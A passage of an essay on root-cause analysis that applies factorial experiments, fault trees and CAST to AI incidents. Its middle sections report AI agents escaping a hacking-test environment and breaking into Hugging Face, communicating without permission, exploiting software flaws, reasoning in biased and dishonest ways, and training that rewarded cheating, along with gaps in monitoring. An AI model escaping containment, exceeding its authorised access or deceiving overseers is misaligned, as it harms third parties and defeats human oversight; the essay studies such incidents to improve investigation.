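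A team that tests each change separately before merging sees increases of 2 and 3 points and may approve both. If the company releases A in March and B in April, the rate goes from 5% to 7% and then to 30%, so B seems to have caused nearly all of the increase. If the order were reversed, A would seem to have caused it. Wright and Puppe cite Schopenhauer's observation that people often call the last change that completes a sufficient set the cause, although strictly the cause is the whole set. Engineers do something similar when they search a product's history for the change at which a fault first appeared. The search is quick and works well if one change is to blame, but if two changes interact, it finds only the later one.

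An ablation measures how much a factor matters in the current version of a system. Anthropic tied a 3% drop to one line of Claude Code's system prompt, and that figure applies to the version of the prompt it tested. Similarly, A causes a 22-point drop only when B is present.

Whether one change dominates depends on what the company counts as a failure, as well as on the four percentages. If it tolerates up to 10% bad answers, removing either change is enough, so neither dominates. If it tolerates only 7.5%, removing B is enough but removing A is not, so B dominates. If it tolerates only 6%, it has to remove both. The engineers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the root cause because they had different standards in mind.

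### Whether interacting causes have shares at all

A company might want to say how much of the 25-point rise came from each change. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that such questions have no answer when causes interact. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of that article, he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. It makes even less sense to ask how much of a plant's height came from fertiliser and how much from water.

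Scientists often try to avoid the problem with the *analysis of variance*. They measure how much of the variation in height among many plants goes with variation in each cause, rather than how much of one plant's height came from each cause. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the plants in the sample. The invented percentages show the same dependence on the sample, since adding A raises the rate of bad answers by 22 points in versions of the model with B and by 2 points in versions without it. If 90% of a company's versions include B, adding A raises the rate by 20 points on average (0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2). At a company where only 10% include B, the average increase is 4 points. A seems five times as important at the first company, although it works the same way at both.

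Lewontin would rather study what geneticists call the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of causes. The four percentages are a small table of this kind. Lewontin allows one exception, for causes whose effects add up. If the version with both changes had given 10% bad answers, A would have contributed 2 points and B 3 by any method of calculation.

Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this because physics has a separate law for each force, which lets us calculate how much each contributes. Sober argues that genes and environment are different, because there is no amount of height that genes would produce without an environment. The training changes are an intermediate case. Each can operate without the other, so each has a separate effect, 2 points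 for one and 3 for the other, but we have no law for assigning the remaining 20 points to either one.

Most of Lewontin's critics and successors have not tried to restore such shares. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. A company that knows a version with A does worse faces the same difficulty, since it still has to find out what in A is responsible. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance and proposes a better measure of causal strength.

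People who have a reason to divide a joint effect can still choose a rule for doing so. Suppose the company refunds £25,000 to customers and wants to charge the cost to the teams that made the two changes. Under the Shapley rule, A's team pays £12,000 and B's team pays £13,000. If they pay in proportion to what each change did alone, they pay £10,000 and £15,000. If each team pays for what its change added when it was released, and A came first, they pay £2,000 and £23,000. Shapley shares don't depend on the order of release, and factors that play the same part get equal shares. Those are good reasons to consider the rule fair, but they don't make the shares a measurement of anything in the model.

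Legal and moral philosophers divide causes for similar purposes. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, considers whether courts could apportion responsibility for harm by comparing causes, given that "a more important cause" has several meanings. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) bases partial responsibility on partial causal contribution, to help answer questions such as who owes compensation. But when two people's wrongful acts were both necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each liable for all of it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates the question of what caused the harm from the questions of who is responsible and who is finally liable. A rule for splitting the refund determines who should pay.

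The same rule would be a poor guide to repairs. A company that relied on the Shapley shares would expect to save 12 points by removing A but would actually save 22. If it then removed B as well, it would expect to save another 13 points but would save only 3.

### The experiment that would reveal an interaction

To find an interaction, a team can run a *factorial experiment*, in which it tests every combination of the factors it suspects. With two changes this takes four versions. The team compares A's effect when B is present with its effect when B is absent:

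(30 − 8) − (7 − 5) = 20 points

If the answer were zero, the effects would simply add up.

Each additional factor doubles the number of versions, because the team has to test every existing combination with and without it. Three factors take 8 versions, six take 64 and ten take 1,024. Removing ten factors one at a time takes only ten new versions, which helps explain that method's appeal.

Testing only some of the combinations takes less work but may not show which ones cause the failure. Suppose a team suspects three training changes and can train only four versions of the model. It tests each change alone, and then all three together. If only the last version fails, the failure might need all three changes, or any two might be enough, since the team tested no version with exactly two. The team would know that the changes do harm together but not whether it had to undo one of them or two.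 Testing the three versions with two changes each would settle this. Statisticians have worked out good ways to choose which combinations to test, but leaving any out makes some interactions indistinguishable from other effects.

The cost also depends on what the factors are. If they are system prompt lines or time limits, every version can use the same weights, and the team only has to rerun its evaluations. If they are changes to the training, each combination needs a new training run. One run of each may not be enough, because two runs with the same data and rewards can produce somewhat different models, for example when the training examples are shuffled differently. A team that trained each combination of six changes three times would need 192 runs. It could save money by repeating only the last stage of training or by using a smaller model, though the smaller model might not show the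 same interaction.

Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects, because the calculation combines the chance errors of four measurements. If the team gave each version 1,000 coding tasks, the typical chance error would be about 1.1 points for the effect of A alone and about 2 points for the interaction. An interaction of 20 points would be obvious, but one of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Halving the error would take four times as many tasks.

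With so many combinations, a team has to choose its factors carefully. *Interpretation of Interaction*, a statistical review, distinguishes primary factors, whose effects are the main interest, from intrinsic factors, which describe the individuals under study. According to the review, the most interesting interactions between two factors include at least one primary factor. For a language model, the reward signal would be primary and the kind of task a user sets intrinsic. The team can look for interactions between them without extra training by sorting the results by kind of task.

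An experiment like this can't cover everything that goes wrong in a release. Engineers can run the missing test on a saved checkpoint to see whether it would have caught the false reports, but they can't repeat the release under a manager who listens to testers. They have to judge from past decisions what a different manager would have done.

### A definite structure without a single root cause

Suppose a team has trained and tested all eight combinations of its three changes and found that any two together produce false reports. The team then knows which versions fail, which repairs would work and how many it needs. It still can't say which change was *the* root cause, and further experiments on the same changes won't help, because the way they combine to cause the failure doesn't single one out.

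For GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with one change left out, so one of the changes may have been the dominant cause, or none may have been. A post-mortem that blames "a combination of factors" could mean that the investigators tested the combinations and no factor stood out, or that they never tested them. Readers should want to know which, because in the second case one factor might still be the dominant cause.

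Even a complete set of tests covers only the factors somebody listed. Halpern similarly notes that in formal models of causation, a factor counts as a cause only relative to a particular model. For example, nobody can use a model of Sam's lung cancer to show that smoking was a cause if the model has no variable for smoking. Halpern considers this an advantage because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better. People who disagree about a root cause can then look for the variable that one of them left out.

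Investigators also choose what Mackie calls the *causal field*, the range of cases within which they look for a difference. An AI company's investigators will find different causes if they hold different things fixed, as the carriage-builder and the town planner do in Hanson's example of a road accident. Those who take the release process as given will list training changes, while those who take the training as given will list missing tests and overruled warnings. The facts determine which combinations on either list would have led to the failure, but the choice between the lists depends partly on what the company is prepared to change.

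## When the causes lie in several organisations

A company choosing between a list of training changes and a list of missing tests can act on either if it did the training and testing itself. If another firm did the training or the testing, the company loses that choice, and its investigators may know exactly which question to ask next but be unable to require an answer.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this general difficulty the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge officials one by one, by what they contributed and what they knew. He argued that blaming the person at the top ignores how little that person may have influenced events, and that blaming everyone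 ignores the differences between what each of them did.

Mary Dixon-Woods and Peter Pronovost applied the idea to healthcare in *Patient safety and the problem of many hands* (2016). They were concerned with control as well as blame. Many organisations contribute to the risks patients face, but none controls all of them. A hospital can train its nurses to use an infusion pump, for example, but it can't redesign the pump, and the manufacturer can't decide how many nurses work on the ward. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost argued that individual hospitals can't solve such problems with their own fixes, and that the whole sector needs to coordinate.

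### Chains that end at a neighbour's door

Suppose one firm trains the language model that reports tests it never ran, another evaluates it under contract, and a third builds a product on it. Each firm asks "why?" until it can go no further.

The product company asks why its users got false reports, and finds that the licensed model produces them. Only the training firm knows why, so the chain ends there. The evaluation firm asks why it missed the fault, and finds that the list of tests in its contract did not include one for false reports. The training firm wrote the list, so this chain ends there too. The training firm asks why its reward signal favoured answers that sounded finished, and finds that users had rated such answers highly. Those ratings came from the product company, where a time limit had cut the tests short without users being told. Each account is honest but ends with another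 organisation. Anyone who joined the three would find that the questions lead from the product company to the training firm and back.

Investigators can have good reasons for stopping at the boundary of their own organisation. Rasmussen observed that they stop at a cause they know how to fix, and they can seldom fix another firm's mistakes. The hospital method that Smits and colleagues tested has a written rule to stop when the cause lies outside the hospital. Trade secrets and the risk of a lawsuit also discourage firms from answering one another's questions. But if every firm stops at its own boundary, nobody examines what should have passed between them. The training firm may never have told the evaluators that it had changed the reward signal, and neither firm's account has an obvious place for that omission.

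### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Five causes stand out in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report released with it on 26 August.

The first explanation is that training had reinforced cheating. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. During a training run that contributed to this model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more common, and some of them earned a reward. OpenAI concludes only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Anthropic has since found some support for the idea in a simplified simulation it built of the incident. None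 of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but can't confirm it, because Anthropic tested its own models, not OpenAI's.

The second cause was the benchmark, which gave the models 898 hacking tasks to solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents (copies of a model working on their own) discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. According to OpenAI, the agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to break the rules.

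OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI staff also missed or discounted warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise the significance of such communication, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to one of the hacking tests. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and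 in its shorter account that they "should have".

Finally, the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in other firms' software. Some were in a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers, and others were in Hugging Face's systems.

None of the five causes is clearly dominant. OpenAI's estimate suggests that monitoring might have been enough, but an earlier alert would have prevented the break-in only if the people who received it had stopped the test. In June, the staff on call had let it continue. The monitors might therefore have achieved nothing without a stricter rule for responders. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Repairing one software weakness would not have been enough either. OpenAI blocked one on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another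 way to reach the internet.

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", made up of impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This combination may have been rare, but its parts were not. OpenAI's own staff had seen unauthorised communication in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. All three events that OpenAI lists concern the models and their tasks. The missing monitors and neglected warnings appear elsewhere in the report, so a reader who took the "confluence" as the root cause would overlook the decisions people made.

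### Scope as a stopping rule

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one investigator from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examine part of the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

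| Cause named by OpenAI | Who could answer the next "why?" | Could the outside investigators pursue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training reinforced cheating | OpenAI's training teams | No, training was out of scope |
| Benchmark had tasks no OpenAI model had solved | The benchmark's authors and the OpenAI staff who used it | Yes |
| No monitors on these tests | OpenAI's evaluation and safety teams | No, safeguards were out of scope |
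| May warning did not reach those handling the July incident | The team that saw it and the incident responders | No, May was outside the dates |
| Weaknesses in other firms' software | JFrog and Hugging Face | Only as part of the sequence of events |

The outsiders could fully pursue only one of the five causes, the benchmark, which OpenAI had asked them to examine. They found that an impossible task leads agents to search widely for ways to cheat. They also report that the benchmark's creators consider 30% to 40% of its targets impossible to exploit in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models had never solved only 22% of the tasks. OpenAI's scoring did not check whether a model had used the intended method, so it may have counted some of the impossible tasks as solved when a model used another method.

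The scope kept Wijk and colleagues from investigating one possible reason why agents took on work that other agents assigned to them. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this behaviour. In its own report, OpenAI says it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of such training. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was also outside their scope. OpenAI also redacted some of what they wrote about how the main model was trained and used.

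The dates had a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the activities leading up to the breach began in May, so an inquiry that starts on 26 June can describe the agents' habits but not how they acquired them. OpenAI said it chose that date because a model first gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure that day. That is a sensible starting point for a history of the intrusion, but an investigation of its causes needs to start earlier.

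The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their collection grew from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300, all with the models' unedited reasoning, and they revised their report substantially each time. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

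They also disclose the limits of their investigation. They could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could request data but not retrieve it themselves. The transcripts were so long and numerous that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found errors in its analysis and can't rule out that it misled them. They also say that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but both their access and their permission to publish details came from the company under investigation.

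Limited access can narrow an inquiry even further. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can find weak reasoning in it, but they have little chance of finding a cause that the company left out.

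### What METR wanted to ask

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before it agreed the scope with OpenAI, in a post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (listed under 28 July in METR's *Updates*). METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents, and that independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones or at least review it in depth.

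The Decoder divides the proposed questions into two groups. One group concerns the misbehaviour itself, such as which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. The other concerns root causes. Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? Did it appear suddenly? Would the developer's remedies deal with its causes? To answer such questions, METR wants investigators to be able to

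- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, to see how often similar incidents happened during training;
- ideally, carry out ablations on the training data.

Six of the seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on resemble questions in this plan, but the agreement left out almost everything about root causes. METR could reply that it had foreseen this, because it said a full investigation might take weeks or months and a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI established those facts quite well. METR and Redwood later returned to one of the excluded subjects, when two of their employees spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

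Even the full plan would leave part of the problem of many hands unsolved. It would open the developer's training data to outsiders, which would help with the causes that are hardest to see. But the developer can't grant access to JFrog's design records or explain why the benchmark's creators released tasks that nobody could solve, so both chains of whys would still stop at another organisation.

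### Anthropic moves the cause back inside

Anthropic's account of some similar incidents shows that a company can change its mind about where to stop asking why. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation during hacking tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic reviewed the cases with Irregular, which was also running its own investigation, and concluded at the time that the cases were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. That explanation placed the main fault in Irregular's setup.

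By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning.

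The partner's mistake and the model's behaviour both seem to pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline. It also had several models produce the next step from the point where one model, Claude Mythos 5, had committed to a harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always did. This is weak evidence about a whole test, because it covers only one step and Opus 5 had to continue from another model's work, but it suggests that a better-behaved model might have stopped despite the open connection. An investigator at Irregular and one at Anthropic could therefore each find a sufficient fix without looking outside their own organisation.

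Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. It searched the training records and found milder forms of biased reasoning, but these had not become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward them directly. Anthropic also examined its decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without early exercises in accepting failure and respecting limits. Employees had found this version much more usable than one trained with the exercises, and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

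The researchers tested the effect of such exercises by taking a copy of the model from midway through training and training it with more of them. In simulated tests, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. This is close to the kind of ablation METR asked for. The result supports a remedy, but Anthropic still reports that it could not identify a single root cause. The company could run its models, search its data and question its staff without asking anyone's permission, so lack of access can't be the only reason investigations fail to find one.

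METR is to investigate the same incidents independently. Anthropic has agreed to let it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. As of late November, METR's *Updates* listed no report on these incidents. The inquiry has already been useful, because while gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed and that contained a fourth incident.

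Irregular had a similar problem with OpenAI's models. A misconfigured test gave the models internet access, and one of them attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) attributed the access to the misconfiguration and left further questions to Irregular's audit, which was still under way. Anthropic had traced the causes of its own case about as far in July, so OpenAI's explanation may stop there more because it was early than because the two companies differ.

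### A tester that named its own instructions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took a different approach to an incident in its own tests. On 25 July it began a hacking evaluation and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks the models could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the models could and could not use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

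According to OpenAI, the institute named the gap in its own instructions as a potential contributing cause. It could easily have ended its analysis at the models' unnecessary use of real accounts and services outside the test. By including the gap, it identified something it could change before the next test, whatever the developers did.

However, the gap in the instructions doesn't explain why some models caused more trouble than others, since every model in the evaluation presumably worked with the same gap. The uneven count of events suggests that the models differed, but it is hard to say by how much without the number of test runs for each company. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic later judged its own model's behaviour in this evaluation to be severe, and that the behaviour involved dishonesty as well as overreach. The tester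 found a cause in its instructions, and a developer found one in its model. Their accounts fit together better than those of the three imaginary firms because both looked for what they could have done differently.

OpenAI's account is less complete on this point. It emphasises that the institute had switched off some safeguards and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, but it doesn't discuss what in the model's training might have led it to use outside services when nobody had said it could.

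### Who must analyse causes by law

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, roughly the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The article doesn't require them to find a root cause.

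The EU's final code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include in their incident reports a root cause analysis and the chain of events that led to the incident. Companies don't have to sign the code, but OpenAI and Anthropic have. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days and the final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code doesn't prescribe a method or a stopping rule for the analysis, so a signatory could submit a single chain of five answers or an analysis that uses one of the branching methods that safety researchers prefer.

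Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider that reports a serious incident will also have to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that only uses the system must report a serious incident to the provider, but Article 73 does not require it to investigate its own part in the incident. Article 25 helps a little with investigating across companies, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to meet its obligations.

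These rules might not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of it, which OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for only about 5% of the agents, and the internal model for 95%. If the duty covered only Sol, OpenAI would have to analyse the causes of only a small part of the attack and could leave out how it trained the model behind the rest.

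The United States has no equivalent federal duty, though its politicians have taken an interest. In September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in. As far as they know, outsiders have examined it only with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. Such a body could question OpenAI, JFrog, Hugging Face and the benchmark's authors in a single inquiry, which none of them could do alone.

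## Methods that map many causes at once

A federal investigator who could question OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face together would find more causes than a single chain of answers can record. Safety engineers have methods for recording many causes at once and showing how they combine. These methods let a team keep several answers to each "why?". The team still has to decide how far to trace the causes, and the methods differ in how much they help with that.

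### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A *fault tree* puts the failure at the top and the events that could produce it beneath, connected by AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything directly below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the things below it does. In Ohno's machine shop, the metal scrap and the missing strainer would sit under an AND gate, because the shaft wore out only when there was scrap and no strainer. The analyst works downwards to *basic events*, which the tree doesn't break down any further.

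NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the method spread. The nuclear industry began to calculate the risk of accidents after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and two years later the US nuclear regulator published the standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA had given up such calculations after one produced a discouragingly low chance of mission success, but resumed them after the Challenger accident in 1986.

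A fault tree for the release of a model that reports tests it never ran might look like this:

- **Users get a model that makes false test reports** (AND: both of the following)
  - **Training gives the model the habit** (OR: either of the following)
    - A. The reward signal favours answers that sound finished.
    - **The example answers mislead the model** (AND: both of the following)
      - B. New examples always end in success.
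      - C. The team has dropped older examples that admit to unfinished work.
  - **The company releases the model anyway** (OR: either of the following)
    - D. No release gate checks for false reports.
    - E. The manager releases the model whatever the checks show.

PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines the *minimal cut sets* of a tree as the smallest sets of events that cause the failure if they all occur. This tree has four: A and D; A and E; B, C and D; and B, C and E. Each set is enough for the faulty model to reach users and contains no unnecessary events, so every lettered event is an INUS condition in Mackie's sense.

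Suppose A and D happened. An investigator who followed one chain to the missing test would add the test, which would have stopped this release. But A and E could still combine, so the same fault could reach users the next time a manager ignored a result. Blocking all four sets takes at least two repairs, which can be D and E, A and B, or A and C.

Analysts can also use the tree to estimate how likely the failure is, if they know how likely the basic events are. The estimate is easy to get wrong when events share a cause that the tree leaves out. Suppose each event happens in 10% of releases. If A and D are independent, they coincide in 1% of releases. Now suppose the tree leaves out the fact that one release in ten is rushed, and each event has a 55% chance of happening in a rushed release and a 5% chance otherwise. Each event still happens in 10% of releases overall, but A and D coincide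 in 3.25% of them, more than three times as often.

A fault tree therefore doesn't settle where to stop asking why. Someone could draw another tree beneath A to explain why the training team chose that reward signal, and another beneath D. The analyst decides which events count as basic, and the cut sets follow logically from that decision. Two analysts with different trees will get different cut sets, though each can see where the other stopped.

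### An explosion in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that fault trees and other traditional tools rest on an outdated idea of accidents, in which some component fails and the failure spreads. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The reactor burst even though every safety device had worked as designed.

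A fault tree can include "outlet closes and traps gas" like any other event, but only if the analyst thinks of it. At Moerdijk everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so a tree drawn before the explosion would probably have left the reaction out.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents can happen when the model is wrong, even if every part works. The belief about the catalyst had once been correct. Tests had shown that the original pellets did not react, but their composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. An AI company that relies on an old evaluation after changing a model's training takes the same risk.

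### CAST, step by step

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) applied it to a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model automatically enrolled patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model was keeping other sick Black patients out.

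CAST begins by identifying the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the rule that the system should have enforced. Here the loss was injury or death, the hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the programme, and the rule was that high-risk patients must get in. The analysts also list the main events, including the developers' decision to train the model on past insurance claims and have it predict future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are.

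Next the analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. Administrators approved the model, engineers trained it, and the model and the doctors decided which patients to enrol. The analysts then examine each controller in turn. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on CAST list four things to record: the controller's responsibilities for safety, its unsafe actions, the context that explains them, and any flaws in its picture of the process. Walsh and Schulker's findings for the people involved come to this:

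| Controller | Part in the harm | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Used cost as a stand-in for need | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure, and got no feedback from use |
| Administrators | Approved the model | They could not see how it worked and got no feedback on its results |
| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | The model assigned patients automatically, and they trusted it and had a similar bias |

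Next, the analysts look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Doctors and administrators knew things about patients that would have improved the model, but they did not know how it set the scores. None of the three groups could see how well the model was working. The last step is to recommend changes. Walsh and Schulker propose bringing medical experts into the design, predicting a different measure such as the number of active chronic conditions, publishing anonymised results, and considering other ways to divide decisions between the model and the doctors. They warn that handing decisions back to doctors would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

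A 5 Whys investigation could have found the most important technical fault. Sick patients missed out because their scores were low, their scores were low because the model predicted costs, and it predicted costs because the engineers had no better measure of need. But this chain leaves out the doctors' own bias, so a team relying on it might have replaced the model with the doctors' judgement and kept much of the harm. Walsh and Schulker, however, started from an entry in a public database of AI incidents, so their explanations of what people were thinking are probably inferences. In a live investigation, someone would have to ask the people involved.

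For CAST, *Engineering a Safer World* advises starting at the physical process and moving up a level only to explain why the controls at that level did not prevent the unsafe behaviour below. After an aircraft took off from the wrong runway, for example, investigators found that the pilot's airport map was out of date. That led them to the company that supplied the map, and then to the aviation regulator's procedures for keeping maps current. The rule excludes causes unrelated to the accident, but it doesn't set a level at which to stop, so an investigator could go on to ask why the legislature had given the regulator too little money.

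The method works best on failures that lie between teams. The book analyzes an accident at a chemical plant called Citichem, where water reached a chemical that reacts violently with it. The maintenance manager knew that a worker had found water in one tank. The operations manager didn't know this, and moved the only working level gauge from the spare tank to the tank where the water had been found, believing that the spare was empty and unlikely to be needed. Each decision made some sense given what the manager knew. The plant had no system for reporting problems and relied on chance meetings. If the training and evaluation teams behind the false test reports had drawn a control structure, they would easily have seen that no arrow connected them.

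### Leveson's case against the root cause

Leveson rejects the idea of a root cause. One reason is that every cause has earlier causes, which in Leveson's view makes any starting point arbitrary. *Engineering a Safer World* also shows that people can agree on the events and still disagree about what connects them. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines plane approaching Cali, in Colombia, received clearance to fly via a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. The book gives seven explanations for that keystroke, including the pilot's haste, a chart that labelled Rozo with an R although the computer did not, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

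The label also affects what people fix. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it, although outside investigators had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. Two years later the door of another DC-10 opened near Paris and 346 people died.

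The book's account of the Bhopal disaster is harder to reconcile with a belief in root causes than the McDonnell Douglas case, where one could argue that the company simply picked the wrong cause. In 1984 water entered a tank of toxic chemical at a Union Carbide plant in India, and the gas that escaped killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the government blamed a worker who had washed some pipes without a safety disk in place. But managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, gauges did not work, and the equipment for neutralising and burning off gas was out of service or too small. An analysis quoted in the book suggests that several of these safeguards could each have prevented the severe explosion, so many factors pass the but-for test and none is dominant. Leveson adds that if the worker had fitted the disk, something else would have set off an accident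 sooner or later.

That last claim is about future accidents at Bhopal, while the but-for test is about the one that happened, so the two are compatible. The disk may well have made the difference that night and still have been a poor thing to rely on for the next ten years. "Arbitrary" is also a little strong, since an investigator can have a good reason to act on one cause, as Ohno did with the strainer.

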